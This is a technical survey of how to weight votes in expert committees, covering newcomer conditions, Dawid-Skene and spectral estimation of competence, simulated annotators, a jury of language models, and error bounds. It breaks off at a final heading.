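In the five-expert committee, three-to-two majorities are right 74% of the time, so a sixth expert helps if his or her competence is above 0.74. An expert with a competence of 0.8 would lower the error from 0.123 to 0.111, despite being less accurate than the committee as a whole (0.877). Feld and Grofman had proved that, when nobody is worse than chance, a newcomer who is more accurate than the whole committee always helps. One reason is a theorem, listed by Grofman and colleagues, that larger majorities are more likely to be right than smaller ones under the same condition. The committee's closest decisions are therefore its least reliable, so a newcomer who is more accurate than the whole committee exceeds the accuracy needed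 to help.

Adding an expert who is more competent than the average member can make the majority less accurate. Feld and Grofman give the example of a committee with competences 0.5, 1 and 1, whose average is 0.83 and whose majority is never wrong. Adding a fourth expert with competence 0.9 raises the probability of error to 0.025, because that expert and the one with competence 0.5 are sometimes both wrong, which creates a tie.

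Two newcomers lower the error if the product of their odds, p_i/q_i × p_j/q_j, is greater than R/W. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, look for conditions that are easier to check, assuming that everyone is better than chance. They use the fact that R/W is never greater than the odds of the best existing member. If the committee is right by one vote, making one of the correct experts wrong gives a case in which it is wrong by one vote. The second case is less probable than the first by a factor equal to that expert's odds, which are at most the best member's odds. Adding up all such pairs of cases gives the inequality for R and W.

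Two newcomers therefore always help if their log-odds weights add up to more than the weight of the best existing member. A stricter condition, which is easier to remember, is that their average competence is at least that of the best member. Suppose everyone on a committee has competence 0.7, and so a weight of 0.85. Two newcomers with competences 0.6 and 0.65 are less competent, but their weights add up to 1.02, so adding them lowers the probability of error whatever the size of the committee. For a committee of three, it falls from 0.216 to 0.204.

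These conditions are sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. For the five-expert committee, they require the newcomers' weights to add up to more than 2.20, so two equal newcomers would each need a competence above 0.75. The exact condition is that the product of the newcomers' odds be greater than 0.313/0.108 = 2.9. Two newcomers with competence 0.64 satisfy it, but two with competence 0.6 do not and would raise the error from 0.123 to 0.134.

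Ben-Yashar and Nitzan also describe a case in which the decision-maker needs to know only whether each newcomer is of the higher or lower competence, not the competences themselves. Suppose there are only two levels of competence, both above 1/2, as there might roughly be among senior and junior judges. Adding one expert of each level then always lowers the error, whatever the existing mixture, because the stronger newcomer has as much weight as the best possible member, and the weaker one adds to it. With three experts of competence 0.9, adding a pair of 0.9 and 0.6 lowers the error from 0.028 to 0.023, whereas adding two experts of 0.6 doubles it.

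## Estimating competence from agreement between experts, 1979 to 2026

The optimal weighted rule depends on each expert's competence, which can be estimated by comparing past votes with the true answers or, without the true answers, from a long record of votes. When the same experts vote on many questions, the rates at which they agree with each other determine their competences, apart from one ambiguity that no number of votes can remove. A block rule can therefore estimate the competences from the whole table of votes and give the better experts more weight.

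### Competence from rates of agreement

Two competent experts often agree because both usually give the true answer. To measure this, multiply their votes on each question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so if they agree on a share a_ij of the questions, the average product is 2a_ij − 1. In the symmetric model, this average approaches the expression given earlier for the correlation between two votes,

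c_ij = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

as the number of questions grows. The votes supply the left side, and the competences on the right are the unknowns.

Two experts give one equation with two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of questions, their competences could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.74. A third expert adds one unknown but two equations, which is enough to solve for all three:

(2p_1 − 1)² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23.

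Suppose experts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Then 2p_1 − 1 = 0.8 and p_1 = 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 2p_2 − 1 = 0.6 and 2p_3 − 1 = 0.4, so p_2 = 0.8 and p_3 = 0.7.

The estimates would not change any decision for this committee. Majority voting is already the best rule because the two weaker experts have a combined log-odds weight of 2.23, against 2.20 for the strongest. For the earlier committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, good estimates would lower the probability of error from 0.123 to 0.073.

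Estimating competence from agreement requires at least three experts who do better than guessing. Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky (2019), in *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Classification Predictions*, explain why by counting equations. N experts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one equation, so there are enough equations for the N unknowns when N is at least 3. If only one expert is competent and the rest guess, every average product is zero and the competent expert cannot be identified. If two are competent, only their pair has a nonzero average product, which gives one equation for two unknowns.

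The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of questions. With 100 questions, each agreement rate in the example has a standard error between 0.04 and 0.05, so the three pairs might well agree on 78, 66 and 58 questions instead of the expected 74, 66 and 62. The formula then gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.32/0.16 = 1.12 and a competence of 1.03, which is impossible. With 10,000 questions, the standard errors are a tenth as large.

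Rough estimates can be good enough for deciding. In the five-expert committee, the average product is 0.64 for the two strong experts and 0.04 for any two weak ones. After 100 questions, these averages have standard errors of about 0.1 or slightly less. They are too imprecise to show whether the weak experts are better than chance, but they clearly identify the strong pair. That is usually enough, because this committee's best decisions require only roughly correct weights.

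### The mirror image

The calculation for expert 1 used the positive square root of 0.64. The negative root gives competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce the same rates of agreement. This is the mirror-image committee described at the start, which only an assumption about the experts can exclude.

Researchers usually assume that more than half of the experts are better than chance. *Beyond Condorcet*, by Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, instead assumes that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, which means that the log-odds weights sum to more than zero. The two assumptions can lead to opposite choices. Competences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 satisfy only the first assumption, while 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4 satisfy only the second.

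Majority voting also needs such an assumption, since three experts with competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce a wrong majority on 90% of questions. If the decision-maker chooses the right solution, a method that estimates competence can use an expert who is usually wrong by counting that expert's votes in reverse. With the wrong solution, the method gets wrong nearly every question that it would otherwise have got right.

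### Dawid and Skene's method

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic estimation method in 1979. It allows each expert i a separate sensitivity ψ_i and specificity η_i, and it treats θ, the share of questions whose true answer is yes, as unknown. These accuracies would be easy to calculate from the true answers, and could in turn be used to calculate how probable each answer is, so the method alternates between the two calculations.

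1. Start with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote. Let γ_k be the current probability that the answer to question k is yes. At the start it is 1 or 0.
2. Estimate the accuracies as if these probabilities were right. θ is the average of all the γ_k. ψ_i is the sum of γ_k over the questions where expert i voted yes, divided by the sum over all questions. η_i is the corresponding ratio for no votes, with 1 − γ_k in place of γ_k.
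3. Recalculate each γ_k from the new accuracies by Bayes' theorem. The log-odds of yes are log(θ/(1 − θ)), plus log(ψ_i/(1 − η_i)) for each yes vote and log((1 − ψ_i)/η_i) for each no vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, and answer yes wherever γ_k is above 1/2.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximisation (EM). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same two updates for questions with any number of possible answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that step 3 only adds up one term per expert, so the procedure takes little computation.

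The method assumes that all the votes are jointly independent given the true answer, and that each expert's accuracy on a question depends only on the true answer. An extension called GLAD relaxes the second assumption by giving each expert an ability α and each question an easiness β, and setting the probability of a correct vote to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)).

The main drawback is that the method needs many questions. A committee of 12 has 25 unknown quantities to estimate, and some of the estimates may depend on very few votes. If the true answer is yes for only two of ten questions, the estimate of each expert's sensitivity depends on just two votes.

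Poor initial estimates can also spoil the result. Each round raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes under the current estimates, or leaves it unchanged. But the procedure can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates raises the likelihood, although a very different set would. If the majority vote is often wrong, the initial estimates favour experts who share its mistakes, and later rounds may not correct this. Parisi and colleagues point out that the method usually has no guarantee on the quality of its solution.

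This may have happened in the comparison by Purificato and colleagues, where the method did no better than guessing on one collection. It probably converged to a poor solution other than the mirror image of a good one, because the mirror image would have scored far below one half.

### The skill-evaluation equilibrium

Baharad and colleagues use a simpler model, with a single competence for each expert and equal prior chances for yes and no. They start from a 1983 proposal by Grofman and Feld to estimate an expert's competence as the share of questions on which he or she agrees with the majority, an idea close to what later authors call pseudo-competence. These estimates can be inconsistent, because a weighted vote based on them may decide some questions differently from the majority, and measuring the experts against the new decisions gives different estimates.

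In a skill-evaluation equilibrium, the experts' competences determine the probability that the correct answer to each question is yes, and estimating competence from those probabilities gives the same competences. To find an equilibrium, Baharad and colleagues repeat the two steps of Dawid and Skene's method in this simpler model. Each expert's new estimated competence is the average, over all questions, of the current probability that the expert's vote was right.

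They illustrate the procedure with five experts and ten questions whose true answer is always yes. The votes were:

| Expert | True competence | Votes on questions 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | no, no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, no, no |
| 2 | 0.54 | yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, no, yes |
| 3 | 0.92 | yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | no, no, no, no, yes, no, no, no, no, no |
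| 5 | 0.92 | yes on all ten |

Majority voting is right on six of the ten. Expert 5 made no mistakes but opposed the majority on the other four, and so starts with an estimate of only 0.60. Working through the updates gives these estimates:

| Estimates | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6 |
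| After one update | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 9 |
| After two updates | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 10 |
| After three updates | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 10 |

The weighted vote with the starting estimates makes the same decisions as majority voting. But some of these decisions are close, and a close decision counts only partly for or against an expert, so opposing them lowers expert 5's estimate less. Expert 4's estimate falls below 1/2 after one update, and from then on that expert's many no votes count as evidence for yes.

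The published solution, with competences of 0.45, 0.65, 0.83, 0.18 and 0.91, is close to the last row. But if the updates continue, the estimates move towards 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 1. Expert 5 is then treated as infallible, and the other experts' answers have no effect. Ten questions are too few to distinguish an excellent expert from a perfect one, and the rule will repeat any error that expert 5 makes later.

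Baharad and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulated trials for each setting. They drew each competence at random between 0 and 1 and kept only committees that satisfied their unanimity assumption. Majority voting was right about 69% of the time, regardless of the number of experts. In such a committee of N experts, the average competence exceeds 1/2 by only about 0.2/√N, which is too little to meet Berend and Paroush's condition for the error to approach zero as N grows.

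In large committees with a record of 10 questions, weighting experts by their agreement with the majority raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and repeating the updates to make the estimates consistent added 3 more. With 100 questions, the gains were about 21 and 4 points, and accuracy reached 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any estimate of competence.

These simulations favour estimation because nearly half the experts are worse than chance and a weighted rule can reverse their votes. When Baharad and colleagues instead drew the competences between 0.1 and 1, the average rose to about 0.55 and the error of majority voting also approached zero in large committees. The weighted rule still needed considerably fewer experts to reach the same accuracy.

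Most of the weighted rule's remaining errors came from trials in which it found the mirror image and got every question wrong. An accuracy of 94% here largely means that the rule got every question right in most trials and every question wrong in a few. A longer search would probably have helped little. In 99.1% of trials with 500 experts and 100 questions, the solution fitted the votes better than the true competences did, although this does not prove that no better solution exists.

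### The spectral meta-learner

Parisi and colleagues avoid repeated updates by calculating the weights directly from the covariances between experts' votes. The covariance of two experts is the average product of their votes after subtracting each expert's own average vote. It equals

(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²),

where π_i is expert i's balanced accuracy and b is the share of questions with the true answer yes minus the share with the true answer no. Unlike the formula for average products, this one remains correct when experts lean towards one answer.

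For experts with competences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and equally common answers, the covariances form this table:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0.64) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Expert 2 | 0.48 | (0.36) | 0.24 |
| Expert 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | (0.16) |

The table works like a multiplication table for the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. Only the entries outside the diagonal come from the votes, because experts always agree with themselves, whatever their competence. The method, which Parisi and colleagues call the spectral meta-learner, has four steps.

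1. Calculate the covariance for every pair of experts.
2. Fill in the diagonal with values that fit the pattern. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this only requires solving a set of linear equations.
3. Calculate the leading eigenvector of the completed table. It is the list of numbers whose multiplication table, suitably scaled, comes closest to the data, and its entries are proportional to 2π_i − 1.
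4. Choose the sign that makes most entries positive, and use the entries as weights in a vote on each question.

The factor 1 − b² affects all the covariances equally, so steps 1 to 3 rank the experts without showing how accurate they are. To find the accuracies, one can use covariances among three experts at a time. In the method of Jaffe and colleagues, as Lee and colleagues describe it, dividing such a triple covariance by the covariance of two of the experts gives −2b(2π_k − 1) for the third. The pairwise covariances have already given √(1 − b²)(2π_k − 1) for the same expert, and comparing the two values gives b. Each expert's sensitivity and specificity then follow from b, the balanced accuracy and the expert's average vote.

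The ranking requires only that each pair of experts be independent given the true answer, a weaker assumption than Dawid and Skene's. This assumption still matters in practice because experts who share errors look more competent than they are. Lee and colleagues found that the triple-covariance method often did worse than a plain average when the experts were language models.

The spectral meta-learner's weights also differ from the optimal log-odds weights. The two are nearly proportional for competences close to 1/2 but not for very accurate experts. Under the optimal rule, one expert of competence 0.99 outweighs eleven of competence 0.6. The spectral meta-learner gives them weights proportional to 0.98 and 0.2, so the same expert outweighs only four. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly when one expert is much better than the rest. It also needs enough questions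 to estimate the covariances accurately, which is hard when each expert answers only a few.

Parisi and colleagues tested the method on 600 questions, with votes from 100 simulated experts whose balanced accuracies were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate expert received the largest weight in at least 80% of runs, and the weighted vote was significantly more accurate than majority voting. This accuracy also makes the weighted vote a good starting point for Dawid and Skene's method. When 33 of the 100 experts aimed at a different set of answers, Dawid and Skene's method sometimes settled on a poor solution if it started from the majority vote.

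Parisi and colleagues also found this advantage with real data, when they applied 33 machine-learning algorithms to 17 data sets from medicine, finance and other fields. The choice of starting point made little difference where the algorithms were roughly independent. On data sets where the typical algorithm was barely better than chance, starting from the spectral weights avoided some very poor results. Its median accuracy was at least as high as that of starting from the majority vote on every data set.

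### A simulated test with twelve annotators

The gains over majority voting are easiest to measure when the experimenter knows the true answers. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated people who check whether a computer has put a product in the right category. Each run had 1,500 yes-or-no items and 12 annotators. Five annotators were good (accuracy 0.85 to 0.97), five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72) and two were at chance or worse (0.35 to 0.50). Each item received three, five or seven votes from different annotators, so each annotator cast at least 375 votes on average. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged over 60 runs.

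| Annotators | Rule | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | Majority voting | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.910 |
| Original mixture | Dawid–Skene | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.970 |
| Two worst replaced by mediocre ones | Majority voting | 0.854 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Two worst replaced by mediocre ones | Dawid–Skene | 0.887 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Original mixture, leaning towards no | Majority voting | 0.794 | 0.841 | 0.868 |
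| Original mixture, leaning towards no | Dawid–Skene | 0.881 | 0.950 | 0.975 |

Dawid and Skene's method gained six to seven points over majority voting with the original mixture. Replacing the two worst annotators with mediocre ones halved the gain, mainly because majority voting improved. In the last two rows, annotators were ten points less accurate when the true answer was yes and ten points more accurate when it was no. The gain rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points because majority voting cannot correct for this bias toward no.

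These figures show what the method can achieve when its assumptions hold, because the simulated annotators err independently and each is equally accurate on all items with the same true answer.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule that a company had used. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted decision and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. With three votes per item this rule was no more accurate than majority voting, and with seven it was only about two points more accurate. Anyone who agrees with the decisions more often than not eventually reaches the upper limit, so the good and mediocre annotators ended with the same weight. Going through the items up to twenty times made almost no difference. Dawid and Skene's method also uses agreement, but unlike the company's rule it produces weights that reflect how accurate each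 annotator is.

### A jury of language models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on real answers from nine small language models, whose accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. Of the 1,560 questions, 1,440 were multiple-choice with four options and 120 were arithmetic problems with numerical answers, so none was a yes-or-no question.

They used a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method, which has one reliability for each model and treats all wrong answers as equally likely. They estimated the reliabilities from the models' answers to half of the questions, without using the correct answers, and measured accuracy on the other half. The results are averages over ten such splits.

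The models could contribute either a single answer or a distribution over several answers, based on eight samples. Under the second option, a model that chose A in five samples and B in three would give five eighths of its vote to A and three eighths to B. The table separates the effect of these distributions from the effect of the weights.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights estimated without correct answers | Weights estimated from correct answers |
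|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Most frequent of eight answers | 63.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| Distribution of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

The top row is the relevant comparison with majority voting. With one answer per model, the estimated weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points. Using distributions instead of single answers, with equal weights, raised it by 8.4 points. The two gains overlap, so together they come to 13.9 points, and the weights add only 5.5 points once the rule uses distributions. Taking the most frequent of eight answers barely raised accuracy under equal weights, so the benefit of distributions does not come simply from asking each model more often.

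The estimated weights were about as good as weights based on correct answers. They were 0.7 points worse on single answers and 0.7 points better on distributions. The difference on distributions was not statistically significant when Rozza and colleagues accounted for how both estimates would vary with a different set of questions.

The gain over majority voting is large partly because the models differed so much in accuracy. The best model alone scored 75.0%, 12 points more than a vote that counted every model equally. Voting with the estimated weights still scored below 75.0% when the committee used single answers. When it used distributions, the committee beat the best model by about two points. Most of that gain came from the arithmetic problems, on which a different model was strongest.

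Weighting also introduces some errors. On 61% of the questions, the correct answer had more votes than any other, so majority voting was right on all of them. The weighted rule with single answers was right on 94% of them. On another third of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but that answer did not have the most votes. Weighting raised accuracy on these from 6% to 45%, which more than made up for the loss.

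Two wrong votes on a yes-or-no question always agree, so incompetent experts can agree as often as competent ones. With three or more options, two wrong experts often give different answers. Rozza and colleagues prove that the mirror-image ambiguity then disappears if at least three experts differ from random guessing and their answers follow the model. The measured gains therefore do not show how often the method would choose the wrong solution on yes-or-no questions.

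Even so, the result depended on the starting reliabilities. In all ten divisions of the data, the single answers also fitted a solution that gave the best models very low reliabilities and was right on fewer than 10% of questions. This solution had a higher likelihood than the good one, so choosing by likelihood would have selected the wrong solution. The procedure avoided it when every model started with a reliability of 0.6 and always reached it when every model started with 0.3. Starting from a belief that the experts are fairly competent therefore had much the same effect as the assumption that excludes the mirror image.

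Small committees were more likely to reach a similar bad solution. In one variant, which counted each model's distribution as one answer instead of eight, this happened to 58 of the 84 possible committees of three models, with an average accuracy of 16%. Counting all eight answers prevented it in every committee the researchers tried.

Rozza and colleagues suggest measuring how often the weighted rule agrees with the most popular answer, a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. In one division of the data, the bad solutions agreed with the most popular answer on an average of 17% of questions, and the others on 67%. Flagging every solution below 40% agreement caught 54 of the 58 bad solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 26 others. The check depends on the most popular answer usually being right.

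## What not knowing competence costs, 2013 to 2025

A decision-maker who knows the experts' competences can use the optimal weighted rule. The loss from not knowing them is the increase in the probability of error when the decision-maker instead uses a rule based only on the votes. For a committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the probability of error is 0.073 under the optimal weighted rule and 0.123 under majority voting, so the loss is 0.05.

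The exact error of the optimal rule is a sum over 2^N vote patterns for N experts, which is impractical to compute for a large committee. Since 2013 researchers have found short formulas that give upper and lower bounds on this error, and these bounds show which committees lose most from majority voting. A decision-maker who has the experts' votes on many questions can recover part of the loss by checking how often each expert agrees with the majority of the others.

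### The committee potential

Berend and Kontorovich measure how much a committee knows by its potential,

Φ = Σ (p_i − 1/2) log(p_i/q_i).

An expert of competence 0.6 adds 0.04 to the potential. An expert of competence 0.9 adds 0.88, about as much as 22 experts of competence 0.6. An expert of competence 0.1 also adds 0.88, because both factors are negative when competence is below 1/2 and their product is positive.

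The potential limits the optimal rule's probability of error on both sides:

3 / (8[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ E_opt ≤ exp(−Φ/2).

This formula has 3/8 in the lower bound, as in Berend and Kontorovich's 2014 conference version. The paper's 2018 text has 3/4 there, but its proof omits a factor of one half.

For a vote with log-odds weights w_i, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound exp(−2Φ²/Σw_i²), which is loose when one expert is much better than the rest. Suppose the first expert's competence approaches 1 while the others' stays fixed. Then w_1 grows without limit, Φ is roughly w_1/2, and Σw_i² is roughly w_1². The bound therefore approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, although the true error approaches zero because the first expert's vote outweighs all the others.

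Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each weighted vote. A nearly perfect expert's vote has a wide range, since it could move the total by 2w_1, but it almost never goes the wrong way. Berend and Kontorovich use an inequality that Kearns and Saul published in 1998, which also uses the expert's competence. With it, the exponential argument behind Chernoff's bound shows that the probability of error is at most exp(Φt²/2 − Φt) for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = 1, where it equals exp(−Φ/2).

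The lower bound depends on the lead L, the total weight of the correct votes minus that of the wrong ones. Its expected value is 2Φ and its variance is at most 4Φ, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 4√Φ of 2Φ with probability at least 3/4. Reversing a pattern of votes makes every correct expert wrong and every wrong expert correct, and the original pattern is e^L times as probable as the reversed one. Since L is usually at most 2Φ + 4√Φ, the reversed patterns, on which the rule fails, cannot be too rare.

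For the five-expert committee, Φ is 1.88 and the bounds are 0.00004 and 0.39, which are too far apart to be useful in practice. But they imply that as a committee grows, the optimal rule's error tends to zero if and only if the committee's potential, Φ, grows without limit.

This condition is weaker than the one for majority voting. When competences are near 1/2, the potential is about 4Σ(p_i − 1/2)². For the earlier sequence p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4√i), it grows like (ln N)/4, so the optimal rule's error tends to zero, but very slowly. That error is about 0.12 with 101 experts, 0.08 with 1,001 and 0.06 with 10,001. The majority's error stays near 0.16 however many experts join, because majority voting gives every vote equal weight.

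When competence declines faster, as p_i = 1/2 + 1/(4i), the potential stays finite. A sharper lower bound, given below, shows that no rule can then bring the error under 0.20, even with unlimited experts of known competence. Following the first expert alone gives an error of 0.25.

### A sharper bound

A closer upper bound is also simpler:

E_opt ≤ ½ ∏ √(4p_i q_i).

Kontorovich and Avital give a short proof of the bound. Each pattern of votes has one probability under each of the two states. The optimal rule chooses the more probable state, so the pattern adds half of the smaller probability to the error. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is at most √(ab). Whichever way expert i voted, one of the pattern's probabilities contains the factor p_i and the other contains q_i, so the product of the two probabilities is ∏ p_i q_i for every pattern. There are 2^N patterns, so the error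 is at most ½ × 2^N × ∏ √(p_i q_i).

In *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), Gao, Lu and Zhou proved the bound without the factor of one half. In *On the efficiency of data collection for multiple Naïve Bayes classifiers* (2019), Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings added that factor and showed that the resulting bound is always tighter than exp(−Φ/2). For equally competent experts, the new bound is half the Chernoff bound given earlier, provided that a coin toss breaks ties.

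The same reasoning gives a lower bound. The smaller of a and b is exactly √(ab) multiplied by exp(−½|log(a/b)|). For a pattern of votes, log(a/b) is the weighted sum of the votes, W. The error therefore equals the upper bound multiplied by the average of exp(−|W|/2) over all patterns, counted equally. The average size of W is at most √(Σw_i²), which gives

E_opt ≥ ½ ∏ √(4p_i q_i) × exp(−½√(Σw_i²)).

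Gao and colleagues had a constant of 1/4 in front of the product and no 1/2 in the exponent. Manino and colleagues improved the constant to 0.36 and added the 1/2, and Kontorovich and Avital raised the constant to 1/2.

If the competences stay away from 0, 1/2 and 1, the logarithm of the product grows in proportion to N, but √(Σw_i²) grows only like √N. The two bounds therefore have the same exponential rate, which must also be the rate for the probability of error. The bounds based on the potential do not determine this rate, because their exponents are roughly Φ/2 and 2Φ.

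### How far majority voting falls short

The table compares the bounds with exact errors for three committees of five. The first two both have an average competence of 0.678.

| Competences | Lower bound | Optimal rule | Upper bound | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.65 | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.355 | 0.193 |
| 0.99, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.183 |
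| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.169 | 0.123 |

Majority voting does about equally well on the committee of similar experts and on the one with an outstanding member. For the similar experts it is the optimal rule, so knowing their competences would not reduce the error. Its error on the committee with an outstanding member is twice the upper bound on the optimal rule's error and 18 times that rule's actual error.

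In a large committee, it is easier to compare how fast the two errors shrink. Chernoff's argument gives each expert a factor p_i t + q_i/t, where t is a positive number chosen to minimize the bound. For the optimal rule, t can differ between experts, and the best choice makes the factor 2√(p_i q_i). Majority voting gives all votes the same weight, so t must be the same for everyone. Gao and colleagues prove that both calculations give the exact exponential rate, under conditions that keep competences from being too extreme. The majority's rate is never better than the optimal rate, and equals it only if all competences are equal.

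If half of a large committee has competence 0.7 and the other half 0.65, majority voting needs about 2.5% more experts than the optimal rule to reach the same small probability of error. With competences of 0.9 and 0.6, it needs 58% more. If the weaker half has competence 0.4 instead of 0.6, the optimal rule does as well as before, but majority voting needs nearly four times as many experts as the optimal rule.

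The price of ignorance is also easy to calculate for experts drawn at random from a population whose average competence is above 1/2, the case in which majority voting is the best single-question rule for someone who cannot tell the experts apart. For a decision-maker who can see each chosen expert's competence, Manino and colleagues show that the average error is at most

½ [2 E√(p(1 − p))]^N,

where E is the average over the population. If competence is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the expression in brackets is 0.785. The corresponding figure for majority voting is 2√(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.866, so it needs about 1.7 times as many experts in a large committee. Manino and colleagues ran their simulations with a less competent population, which has an average competence of 0.57 and in which about a third of the experts are worse than chance. There majority voting needs about eight times as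 many.

Knowing the experts' competences also helps when there are many questions and a limited number of votes. The decision-maker can calculate how certain each answer is so far and ask the next expert about the least certain one. Manino and colleagues prove that this at least doubles the exponential rate at which the probability of error falls. In their simulations with an average of 20 votes per question, it made errors about ten times rarer, even when each expert answered as many as 40% of the questions.

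### Uneven priors and experts who lean

Kontorovich and Avital extend the bounds to a prior probability θ of yes and to experts with different sensitivity and specificity. The upper bound becomes

E_opt ≤ √(θ(1 − θ)) × ∏ √(4π_i(1 − π_i)),

where π_i is expert i's balanced accuracy. When every π_i is at least 1/2, their lower bound simplifies to the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, multiplied by ∏ 2(1 − π_i). For experts who are equally accurate on both answers, they prove a better one, the same as above but with the smaller of θ and 1 − θ in place of ½.

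In the earlier example of three experts with competence 0.8, where the correct answer is yes in 10% of cases, the best rule errs with probability 0.056, and the bounds on that error are 0.015 and 0.154. For three experts with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.6, where yes and no are equally common, the best rule errs with probability 0.103, and the bounds are 0.046 and 0.291.

The upper bound is loose when the prior is very uneven. If the experts all guess and θ is 0.1, always answering no is wrong with probability 0.1, but the bound is 0.3. The bound is also loose for a single excellent expert. With competence 0.99, the expert errs with probability 0.01, but the bound is nearly 0.10. This accounts for most of the gap between the optimal error and the upper bound for the committee with an outstanding member.

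### Agreement with the majority of the others

Majority voting can help to measure the experts whose votes it combines. Take the majority of everyone except expert i, with a coin toss for ties, and let r_i be the probability that it is right. Expert i agrees with this majority when both are right or both are wrong. The votes are independent given the true answer, so the probability of agreement is

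p̃_i = p_i r_i + q_i(1 − r_i).

Sevüktekin and Singer call this the expert's pseudo-competence and put it into the log-odds formula, giving each vote the weight log(p̃_i/(1 − p̃_i)). The decision-maker can estimate pseudo-competence without any true answers, as the share of questions on which the expert agreed with the majority of the others.

Leaving out the expert's own vote matters because experts always agree with themselves. If one member of a committee of three tosses a coin and the other two have competence 0.7, the coin-tosser agrees with the majority of all three 71% of the time, but with the majority of the other two 50% of the time.

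Pseudo-competence usually differs from true competence. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula gives

p̃_i − 1/2 = (2r_i − 1)(p_i − 1/2).

If the others' majority is always right, an expert's pseudo-competence equals their competence. If r_i is between 1/2 and 1, pseudo-competence is on the same side of 1/2 as competence but closer to 1/2, so it understates the competence of good experts and overstates that of bad ones. The table shows the result for the five-expert committee.

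| Competence | Accuracy of the others' majority | Pseudo-competence | Optimal weight | Weight from pseudo-competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.705 | 2.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.855 | 0.571 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The strong experts lose more because they are compared with a weaker group. The optimal rule gives a strong expert 5.4 times the weight of a weak one, but the weights from pseudo-competence give a ratio of only 3. Any ratio above 1.5 produces the same decisions on this committee, so the new rule decides every question as the optimal rule does and errs with probability 0.073.

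Two experts might in principle change places in the ranking, since each is compared with a different group. To see when this can happen, compare experts i and j. Their groups differ only in that i's contains j and j's contains i. Working through the formula gives

p̃_i − p̃_j = (p_i − p_j)(2r_ij − 1),

where r_ij is the accuracy of the others' majority after removing i and replacing j with a coin toss. The ranking is therefore correct whenever r_ij is above 1/2. Sevüktekin and Singer prove that it is correct for three or more experts who are all better than chance, and for any large enough committee on which majority voting is consistent.

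When r_i is above 1/2, an expert's pseudo-competence cannot exceed r_i, so even a perfect expert appears no more accurate than the majority of the others. In a committee with competences 0.99, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the four weak experts have a majority accuracy of 0.648, and the best expert's pseudo-competence is only 0.645. The rule follows the best expert unless all four others disagree. Its probability of error is 0.034, much closer to the optimal rule's 0.010 than to majority voting's 0.183.

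The method can fail badly when a strong expert is grouped with weak ones. With competences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority of all three is right 59% of the time, but the two weak experts without the strong one are right only 40% of the time. The strong expert's pseudo-competence is then 0.42, lower than the weak experts' 0.47. As a result, the weighted rule always chooses the opposite of the strong expert's answer and is wrong on 90% of questions. The method therefore needs a majority that stays better than chance after the removal of any one expert, and no one can tell from the votes alone whether it does.

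### The guarantee for large committees

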